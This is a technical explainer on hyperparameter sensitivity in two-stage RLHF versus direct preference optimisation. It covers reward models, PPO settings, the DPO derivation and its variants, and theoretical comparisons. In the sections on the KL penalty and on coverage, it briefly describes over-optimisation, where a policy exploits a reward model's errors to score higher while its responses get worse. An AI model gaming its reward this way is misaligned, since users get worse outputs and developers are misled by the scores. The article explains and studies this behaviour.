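# Hyperparameter sensitivity in two-stage RLHF, and whether single-stage preference optimisation replaces the reward model

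## The two-stage pipeline and the settings it has

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Classic RLHF has two stages. Developers first collect records of which of two responses people preferred and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to produce responses that score higher. Each stage has hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers must choose before training because training does not learn them.

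Since 2023 a rival family of methods has trained the language model directly on the preference records, with no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that DPO needs less memory and does not require the model to generate text during training, which makes it much easier to implement. It is less clear whether DPO is also easier to tune. The two questions to settle are how much the results of RLHF depend on its settings, and whether training without a reward model removes that dependence or moves it somewhere else.

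The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on human choices between video clips a second or two long, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using 5,000 comparisons to teach a style of writing and 60,000 to teach summarising. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) covered summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples. In *Training language models to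 follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Their model, InstructGPT, is the usual reference point for the two-stage pipeline.

### From example answers to preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call the model in training the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, so a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 possible actions at every step.

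Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before any preference training. People write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of those answers. Stiennon and colleagues observe that the training loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate the poor examples along with the good ones. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that some goals are very hard to specify, such as making a reply funny, though people can usually pick the funnier of two replies.

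A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Collecting pairs one at a time is slow, so Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

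These labels are noisy. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models came close to that rate, predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on 72% of the time and those of other labellers 70%.

### The reward model

To turn choices into scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model then puts the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

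$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%; at two points higher, it is 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in rating gives the chance that one player beats the other. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them, and the scores have no natural zero.

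The assumption can fail when several people's preferences are pooled. Zeng and colleagues describe three people, each with a consistent ranking of three answers, whose pooled choices form a cycle, with two thirds preferring the first answer to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce these pooled preferences. DPO relies on the same assumption, so this weakness is no reason to favour either approach.

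Training the reward model means adjusting its weights until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which produced probabilities for the next token, has been replaced with one that produces a single number.

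Ouyang and colleagues reported that changing the reward model's learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. The number of epochs (passes through the data) mattered a great deal, since more than one quickly led the model to memorise the training pairs. Even a single epoch caused overfitting when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, because a response ranked among nine appears in eight separate pairs. They prevented this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss but trained less stably, and the team used 6-billion-parameter reward models for every policy they trained. These findings come from one team's data, appear in an appendix, and rest partly on preliminary runs.

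### The reinforcement-learning phase

The second stage needs prompts but no further human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second copy, the reference model, stays frozen. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL divergence measures that movement: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the policy gives a response and the probability that the reference model gives it. Suppose the policy has come to give some response 100 times its original probability. The logarithm is 4.6, so with β at 0.02 the response loses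 0.09 points of reward, and with β at 0.1 it loses 0.46.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are less reliable elsewhere, and a policy optimised too far against those scores can score higher while its responses get worse (over-optimisation).

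The two stages are linked through β, which sets how many points of reward are deducted per unit of divergence. Its effect therefore depends on how widely the reward model's scores spread. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero, but reported no rescaling of the spread. The β of 0.05 used by Stiennon and colleagues and the 0.02 used by Ouyang and colleagues are therefore not on a common scale. A developer who retrains the reward model and gets more widely spread scores has also, in effect, lowered β.

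The standard algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores each complete response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. A single score for a whole response does not show which tokens contributed to it, so PPO trains another network, the critic, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the difference between the reward that followed it and the reward the critic had predicted. If the critic predicts a final score of 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, the simplest estimate of the advantage is 0.3. PPO then adjusts the policy's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

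That last step gives the method its name. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a limit on the adjustment because maximising the objective without one would make updates too large. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy sampled it, and clips the ratio to a band around 1. With a clip range of 0.2, if a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 12% brings no further gain. If its advantage was negative, lowering its probability below 8% brings none. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to a trust region, which limits policy change more strictly but takes much more computation. Unlike the KL penalty, which restrains the policy's total distance from the reference model, the clip only restrains change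 relative to the policy at the start of each round, so small changes can still add up over many rounds.

The procedure uses four networks. Training updates the policy and the critic but leaves the reference model and the reward model fixed. Stiennon and colleagues kept the critic separate from the policy because updates to a critic that shares the policy's weights can partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining. They started the critic as a copy of the reward model. A separate critic takes more memory, and some later algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), do without a critic.

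### The settings

The table lists the main settings of both stages. The values come from Ouyang and colleagues, except for the policy's learning rate and the λ used to estimate advantages, which come from Stiennon and colleagues.

| Stage | Setting | What it controls | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Size | Capacity to tell responses apart; memory and computing cost in both stages | 6 billion parameters |
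| Reward model | Initialisation | What the network can already do before it sees a comparison | GPT-3 (6 billion), fine-tuned on public language datasets |
| Reward model | Learning rate | Size of each change to the weights | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reward model | Epochs | Number of passes over the comparisons, and so the risk of memorising them | 1 |
| Reward model | Data mix | Which prompts and which models' responses the comparisons cover, and so where the scores are reliable | 33,000 prompts; responses mostly from SFT models, some from PPO models |
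| PPO | Learning rate | Size of each change to the policy's weights | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3 billion parameters); 7 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7 billion) |
| PPO | Batch size | Responses sampled per round; larger batches average out more noise | 512 |
| PPO | β | Price of moving away from the reference model | 0.02 |
| PPO | Clip range | How far a token's probability can usefully move in one round | 0.2 |
| PPO | Advantage estimation | How far credit rests on the critic's predictions and how far on the rewards that actually followed | No discounting of later reward; λ = 0.95 |
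| PPO | Reward normalisation | Zero point of the scores and, where it includes rescaling, the effective strength of β | Mean score of human demonstrations set to 0 |
| PPO | Critic initialisation | Quality of the critic's predictions in the first rounds | Copy of the reward model |
| PPO | Sampling temperature | Randomness of the responses that the policy tries out | 1 |
| PPO | Response length | Longest response that the policy can produce | About 1,000 tokens |

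The table omits some settings. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates, with a weight of 27.8, to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tasks. Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over each batch of responses, while Ouyang and colleagues made one. Trying every combination of just three values for each of the table's fourteen settings would take nearly 4.8 million runs, so teams search over a few settings and reuse earlier values for the rest. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates for the reward model, but chose the PPO learning rates based on "small amounts of experimentation and rough model size extrapolation".

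### Three senses of "sensitive"

The claim that RLHF is sensitive to its hyperparameters can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

In the most literal sense, sensitivity is how much the outcome changes when one setting changes and everything else stays fixed. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies from the same starting point against the same reward model, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. The policies ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 from the SFT model, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold. These figures alone do not show whether any of the policies wrote bad summaries, but they suggest that guessing β to within a factor of two is not enough to get roughly the same model.

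A second sense of sensitivity is how much results vary across random seeds. The seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data and the starting weights of any new layer. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they instead had the program adjust β during training, by at most 2% at a time, to hold the divergence near a target. In the first stage, Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with between three and ten seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data, because they had found that both data order and the starting weights of the scoring layer affected the result. If a sweep has one run per setting, some of the apparent effect of the setting may come from the seed, and that caution applies to the three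 values of β above.

Another problem is failure to transfer, where settings that work for one model or dataset do badly on the next. The early papers contain hints of this. Ziegler and colleagues used a PPO learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ for their style tasks, and half that rate with half the batch size for summarising. Stiennon and colleagues cut the reward model's learning rate to a third when they moved from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters. These changes don't show that the old settings would have failed, because that would require testing them on the new model or dataset.

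The third sense probably matters most for the tuning burden. A method that works only within a narrow range of β is still easy to tune if the range is the same for every model, because developers can copy a value from a published recipe. If the range changes with each new model or dataset, they have to repeat the search.

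## How DPO removes the reward model, step by step

The fourteen settings in the table above belong either to the reward model or to PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the need for both in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They kept the objective of the reinforcement-learning phase, which is expected reward minus the KL penalty. They then used the formula for the policy that maximises this objective to rewrite the reward model's loss as a loss on the policy itself.

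### The best policy for a given reward

Fix one prompt x and suppose that the rewards are already known. The expected reward and the KL divergence are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit into a single average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^{r/β}, the reward and the reference probability then fold into a single quantity, u:

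$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log u(y)\big],\qquad u(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This looks like the KL divergence between the policy and u. But u is not a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing each value by their sum,

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

repairs this and changes the objective only by log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. What remains is a true KL divergence. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

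$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by e^{r/β}, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. It predates DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β is 0.5.

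| Response | Reference probability | Reward | e^{r/β} | Product | Optimal probability | β log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 7.389 | 3.695 | 0.919 | 0.304 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.075 | −0.696 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.007 | −1.696 |

The products sum to 4.022, which is Z. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.912 and a KL penalty of 0.216, for a net of 0.696. It gives A only 92% of the time because always giving A would raise the reward to 1 but also raise the penalty to 0.347, for a lower net of 0.653.

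Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 different 100-token responses.

### From the policy back to the reward

DPO uses the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

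The last column of the table holds the first term on the right. Each entry is 0.696 less than the true reward, and this difference is β log Z. It is the same for all three responses because Z depends on the prompt and not on any one response. Subtracting B's entry from A's therefore gives 0.304 − (−0.696) = 1, which is the difference between their rewards.

Differences are all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. When the new expression for the reward goes into it, β log Z appears in both scores and cancels:

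$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big).$$

For A and B this is σ(1), or 73%. The sum over 10^450 responses has gone, and so has the reward. The last step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown optimum and to fit it to the recorded choices. The loss on one pair is

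$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big),\qquad \rho=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here ρ is a response's log-ratio, with the subscript w for the chosen response and l for the rejected one. This is the reward model's loss with βρ in place of the score, and researchers call βρ the implicit reward. Computing the loss requires no text generation, only four numbers: the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model.

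Rafailov and colleagues also proved that restricting rewards to this form loses no generality. If the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, every reward function matches some policy's implicit reward, apart from a shift that depends only on the prompt. This shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

### What a training step does

Write r̂_w and r̂_l for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

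$$-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term sets the direction of each step, which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor before it is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the rejected response being preferred, so pairs ranked in the wrong order get more weight. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.05 when the chosen response's implicit reward is three points higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.95 when it is three points lower. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weight can make the model's output degenerate.

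The weight also explains where training stops. Suppose labellers compare A and B many times and pick A in 73% of cases. When the gap in implicit reward reaches 1, each label for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and each label for B narrows it with a weight of 0.73. The two effects cancel because 73% of the labels favour A and 27% favour B, so disagreement among the labels keeps the gap finite.

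The loss depends only on the gap. Lambert therefore warns, in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, that the chosen response's probability can fall during training, as long as the rejected one's falls faster. This drop is sometimes correct. In the example, B beats C, but the best policy still cuts B's probability from 0.3 to 0.075 because A is better than both. The drop becomes a problem when the lost probability goes to responses that don't appear in any pair.

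### When both routes lead to the same policy

The derivation shows that DPO and the two-stage pipeline have the same optimum. Four conditions must hold for a real DPO run to produce the same policy as a real two-stage run with the same β and reference model.

DPO and two-stage RLHF share an optimum if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this also holds when the model is false, as long as some finite set of rewards minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. Both methods then misdescribe cyclic preferences, for instance, in the same way.

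The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response, which a network of fixed size cannot do. The two-stage pipeline has this limitation in both its policy and its reward model, which must be able to express the reward. The restrictions may differ between the two methods, because developers can choose the reward model's size separately, whereas DPO's implicit reward comes from a network exactly as large as the policy.

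The preference pairs must cover the responses that matter. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which, if one never appears in the data, infinitely many policies fit the data equally well. The same happens in the example above if every pair compares A with B. The optimal policy makes A 12.3 times as likely as B, but so does a policy that gives A a probability of 0.37, B 0.03 and C, the worst response, 0.60. Both policies have the same DPO loss. In the reinforcement-learning phase of RLHF, the second policy would sample C often and receive a low score for it, provided the reward model had learned to score C correctly.

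Finally, both methods must reach their optimum. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, stress that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, whereas PPO subtracts a KL penalty throughout training. Practitioners usually stop DPO after a few epochs at most, so the formula for π* may not describe the model they release.

### Pairs that always go the same way

The pushes described earlier cancel only when some labels favour A and others favour B. If labellers always prefer A, the Bradley-Terry probability has to reach 100%. No finite gap achieves this, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows towards infinity and B's probability falls towards zero. Azar and colleagues point out that this holds for any positive β. β should keep the policy near the reference model, but it fails to do so here because it only multiplies the log-ratios, and a larger value cannot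 make an infinite gap finite.

Labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all pick A about half the time. With one label per pair, the recorded preference is always 100% one way. However, a language model shares its weights across all pairs, so opposing labels on similar pairs can still limit each other's effect. The argument applies fully only to a policy that can set each response's probability separately.

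An exact reward model would fail in the same way, by assigning infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that the two-stage pipeline avoids this because reward models in practice underfit. Their scores stay finite, partly because teams regularise the models, so the KL penalty still works. On this account, the reward model is useful partly because it underfits, and removing it removes a restraint on the policy. The paper supports this with reasoning but does not measure it on a language model.

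The paper's experiments are small simulations. One has three responses and three recorded choices, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. Across ten random seeds, DPO always moved to giving only A, whatever the value of β, while the paper's proposed remedy stayed closer to the reference policy when β was high. Another simulation has 1,000 equally good responses and 1,000 coin-flip preferences between them, so the policy should not change. DPO concentrated on a few responses that had happened to win. The remedy came close to leaving the policy unchanged at high β but also failed at low β.

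The remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the unbounded Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats another one drawn from a comparison distribution. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the result as the ordinary KL-regularised objective with a different reward. Because that reward lies between 0 and 1, two responses can never differ by more than 1. The same algebra as before leads to a squared loss that pulls the gap in log-ratios towards a fixed target:

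$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\rho_w-\rho_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

A gap wider than the target now raises the loss. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, and A is always preferred. DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 100% at every β. IPO's gives it 62% when β is 1, 73% when β is 0.5 and 99% when β is 0.1. β therefore affects the optimum again, though a low value still permits a nearly deterministic policy. Lambert lists another variant, conservative DPO, which assumes that each label is wrong with some small probability ε. This also keeps the gap finite, but it adds another setting.

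Under the Bradley-Terry model, changing the comparison responses shifts every reward by the same constant, so the best policy doesn't change. IPO instead maximises the probability that a response wins a comparison, which depends on the responses it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the optimal IPO policy depends separately on the reference model and on how the pairs were sampled. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both IPO and DPO limit how far the ratio between two responses' probabilities moves from the reference ratio, but don't constrain each probability individually, so both can rise or fall together.

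### Settings removed and settings kept

DPO removes nine of the fourteen settings in the earlier table. Three are the reward model's size, initialisation and learning rate. The other six, from the reinforcement-learning phase, are the clip range, advantage estimation, reward normalisation, critic initialisation, sampling temperature and the limit on response length. Developers who generate their own pairs still have to choose a sampling temperature and a length limit, but they do so when collecting data, before training starts.

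Rafailov and colleagues explain that DPO needs neither a critic nor reward normalisation because the term β log Z cancels. This term works as a baseline, the reward that a typical response to the prompt would earn. Leaving it out of the reinforcement-learning objective does not change the optimum, but it can make the gradient very noisy, so teams estimated a baseline with a critic or with the scores of human-written answers.

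Five settings remain. Rafailov and colleagues' defaults were a batch of 64 pairs, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ after a 150-step warm-up, and a β of 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation. Extra epochs, which overfit the reward model in the two-stage pipeline, now overfit the policy. If Azar and colleagues are right about one-sided pairs, stopping early is one of the few remaining restraints on the policy. The source of the pairs matters for the same reason as before, but training cannot add responses to the dataset.

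β also works differently. DPO has no separate reward scores whose spread could alter its strength, and the labels themselves set the size of the gap. For a pair that people judge the same way 73% of the time, the optimal gap in log-ratios is 1/β, which is 2 when β is 0.5 and 10 when β is 0.1. A gap of 10 multiplies the odds between the two responses by 22,000. Spread over 100 tokens, however, it amounts to a change of about 10% in each token's probability. Lambert adds that DPO goes straight for the KL distance that the dataset and β imply, whereas reinforcement-learning runs can adjust β on the way.

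DPO relies on the reference model more heavily than two-stage RLHF does, because the reference model now defines the reward as well as the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the pairs. Where that model is unavailable, as with most public datasets, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses, so that the reference is closer to the text in the data. That fine-tuning has its own learning rate and number of epochs to set. The reference model never changes, so a program can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half.

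### Four other losses

Later methods alter DPO's loss to fix particular weaknesses, and each alteration changes the list of settings. The table shows the settings each method adds or removes relative to DPO. In it, ρ is again a response's log-ratio, and ℓ is its average log-probability per token under the policy alone.

| Method | Loss | Adds | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)$ | – | – |
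| IPO | $\big(\rho_w-\rho_l-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Nothing; β now sets a target gap | Nothing |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)-\gamma\big)$ | Margin γ | Reference model |
| KTO | Good response: $\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z))\big)$; bad response: $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(\rho-z))$ | Weights λ_D and λ_U | The need for pairs |
| ORPO | $-\ell_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)$, where $o=\log\frac{e^{\ell}}{1-e^{\ell}}$ | Weight λ | Reference model, β, separate SFT stage |

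Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) addresses a mismatch in DPO, which trains a ratio to the reference model even though the finished model generates text using only its own probabilities. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore uses that average, scaled by β, as the implicit reward and requires the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by at least γ. They recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. These β values are not comparable with DPO's 0.1, because SimPO divides by length. For a response of 200 tokens, a β of 2.5 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.0125. SimPO's β also no longer sets the penalty for diverging from the reference model, since the loss has no such penalty. Meng and colleagues credit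 a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models for keeping the divergence low in practice, so a developer who drops the reference model relies more on the learning rate to limit divergence.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad on each response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO's reference point is z in the table, the current KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. A good response far above z, or a bad one far below it, has little further effect on training. KTO's labels are simpler, but it adds two numbers to choose, the weights that set how much each kind of label counts. *SLIME* (2026) notes that adjusting these weights lets KTO cope with data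 in which one kind of label heavily outnumbers the other.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes the separate SFT stage. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen responses only and saw the probability of the rejected responses rise as well, because the SFT loss does not penalise them. Their loss keeps the SFT term (−ℓ_w in the table) and adds a penalty, weighted by λ, that compares the odds of the two responses. Training can then start from a pretrained model and needs no frozen copy, and SFT and preference training share one set of settings. Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2.

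## Theoretical comparisons of one stage and two

DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the same policy only under the four conditions in the previous section. Since 2024 several groups have dropped one or more of these conditions and worked out which method degrades more.

### Responses that no pair contains

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved that every policy the two-stage pipeline can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot come from the pipeline. The first result follows from DPO's derivation. If a reward model fits the preference pairs as well as possible, the implicit reward of its optimal policy fits them equally well, so that policy minimises the DPO loss. DPO therefore does not rule out policies that exploit a reward model's mistakes, since any such policy that PPO can find also minimises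 the DPO loss.

The second half rests on a counterexample with three responses and a single recorded choice, in which A beat B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). It reaches its minimum whenever b is zero and a is not, however the policy divides its probability between A and C. The two-stage policy can't assign any probability to C, because C's reference probability is zero.

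The argument depends on that zero, but real language models give every response at least a tiny probability. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between A and B. No pair includes C, so the data don't determine its score. With β at 0.1, the two-stage pipeline also ends at probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for A, B and C if the reward model happens to score C 0.84 points above A. More generally, when every reference probability is positive, each DPO solution is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, and that reward fits the pairs as well as any other, so DPO and the two-stage pipeline have the same set of solutions.

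The theorem also describes which solutions exist, but training reaches only one of them. Suppose the policy stores a separate logit (the raw score that is converted into a probability) for each response. The DPO gradient then raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Training from the reference model therefore moves all the probability to A, as PPO does.

But in a neural network, the same weights affect every response, so training on A and B can also change the probability of C. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts, eight responses and small networks for the policy and the reward model. The preference pairs covered only some of the responses to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them,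 and PPO found the best response to each prompt. The failure can therefore happen under ordinary training, though one experiment this small can't establish how common it is.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that such counterexamples need unanimous preferences, and so infinite rewards. They assume bounded rewards and compare the methods by coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those a policy might give. Assuming that the preference pairs came from the reference model, they measure coverage by the largest ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Global coverage limits this ratio for every policy, while local coverage limits it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy. Local coverage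 is enough for two-stage RLHF, which measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples and so can keep the policy within the covered region, whereas a DPO policy can end up at an infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

Global coverage is a very demanding condition for a language model. There are 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a reference probability of 10^−450 or less, and the limit on the ratio can't be below 10^450. Local coverage can also be poor. A policy at a KL divergence of 10 may give half its probability to a response that was about 500 million times less likely under the reference model. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that the local ratio is reasonably small. Their result means that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage, though it can still work well without one. They also show that shared weights can help DPO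 generalise to good responses that appear in no pair. When this happens, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses should both fall.

### How the error shrinks with more pairs

Even with good coverage, a finite number of pairs leaves some error. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, calculated how fast this error shrinks. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features, and that the logarithm of the policy's probability is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d_P features. They also assume that a solver finds the exact optimum at every stage. With n pairs, the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of the order of

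$$\text{two-stage: }\ \beta K+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\ \beta K+\frac{d_P}{\beta n},$$

where K is the KL divergence between the highest-reward policy and the reference model. The table gives the second term of each formula for 1,000 reward features and 1,000 policy features, with constants omitted.

| Pairs | Two-stage | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | Best β for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
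| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In the two-stage formula, β appears only in βK, so Nika and colleagues conclude that two-stage RLHF could set β to zero. Lowering β in DPO's formula increases the second term but reduces the first. With a million pairs and β at 0.1, DPO's second term is smaller than the corresponding two-stage term, but βK adds another 0.1K. The best compromise is a β on the order of √(d_P/n), which makes DPO's error shrink at the same rate as the two-stage error. The only remaining difference is between d_P and d_R.

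If this carries over to language models, the best β for DPO depends on the size of the dataset. Four times as many pairs would halve the best β, so a value from a published recipe would not transfer to a dataset of another size. The two-stage formula implies no such rule, but it does imply that β should be zero, which is unrealistic. When the pairs cover the features badly, the constants omitted from the formula grow, and a policy without a penalty can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

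Nika and colleagues observe that language models usually have more dimensions (d) than there are preference pairs (n), and infer that two-stage RLHF has the smaller error in that case. However, rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be more than 1 below the best. When d exceeds n, √(d/n) is already above 1, so, ignoring constants, neither formula rules out any possible error.

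When no weighted sum of the features can match the true reward, two-stage RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove. DPO's additional error shrinks as β falls, provided that the policy can still come close to the optimum.

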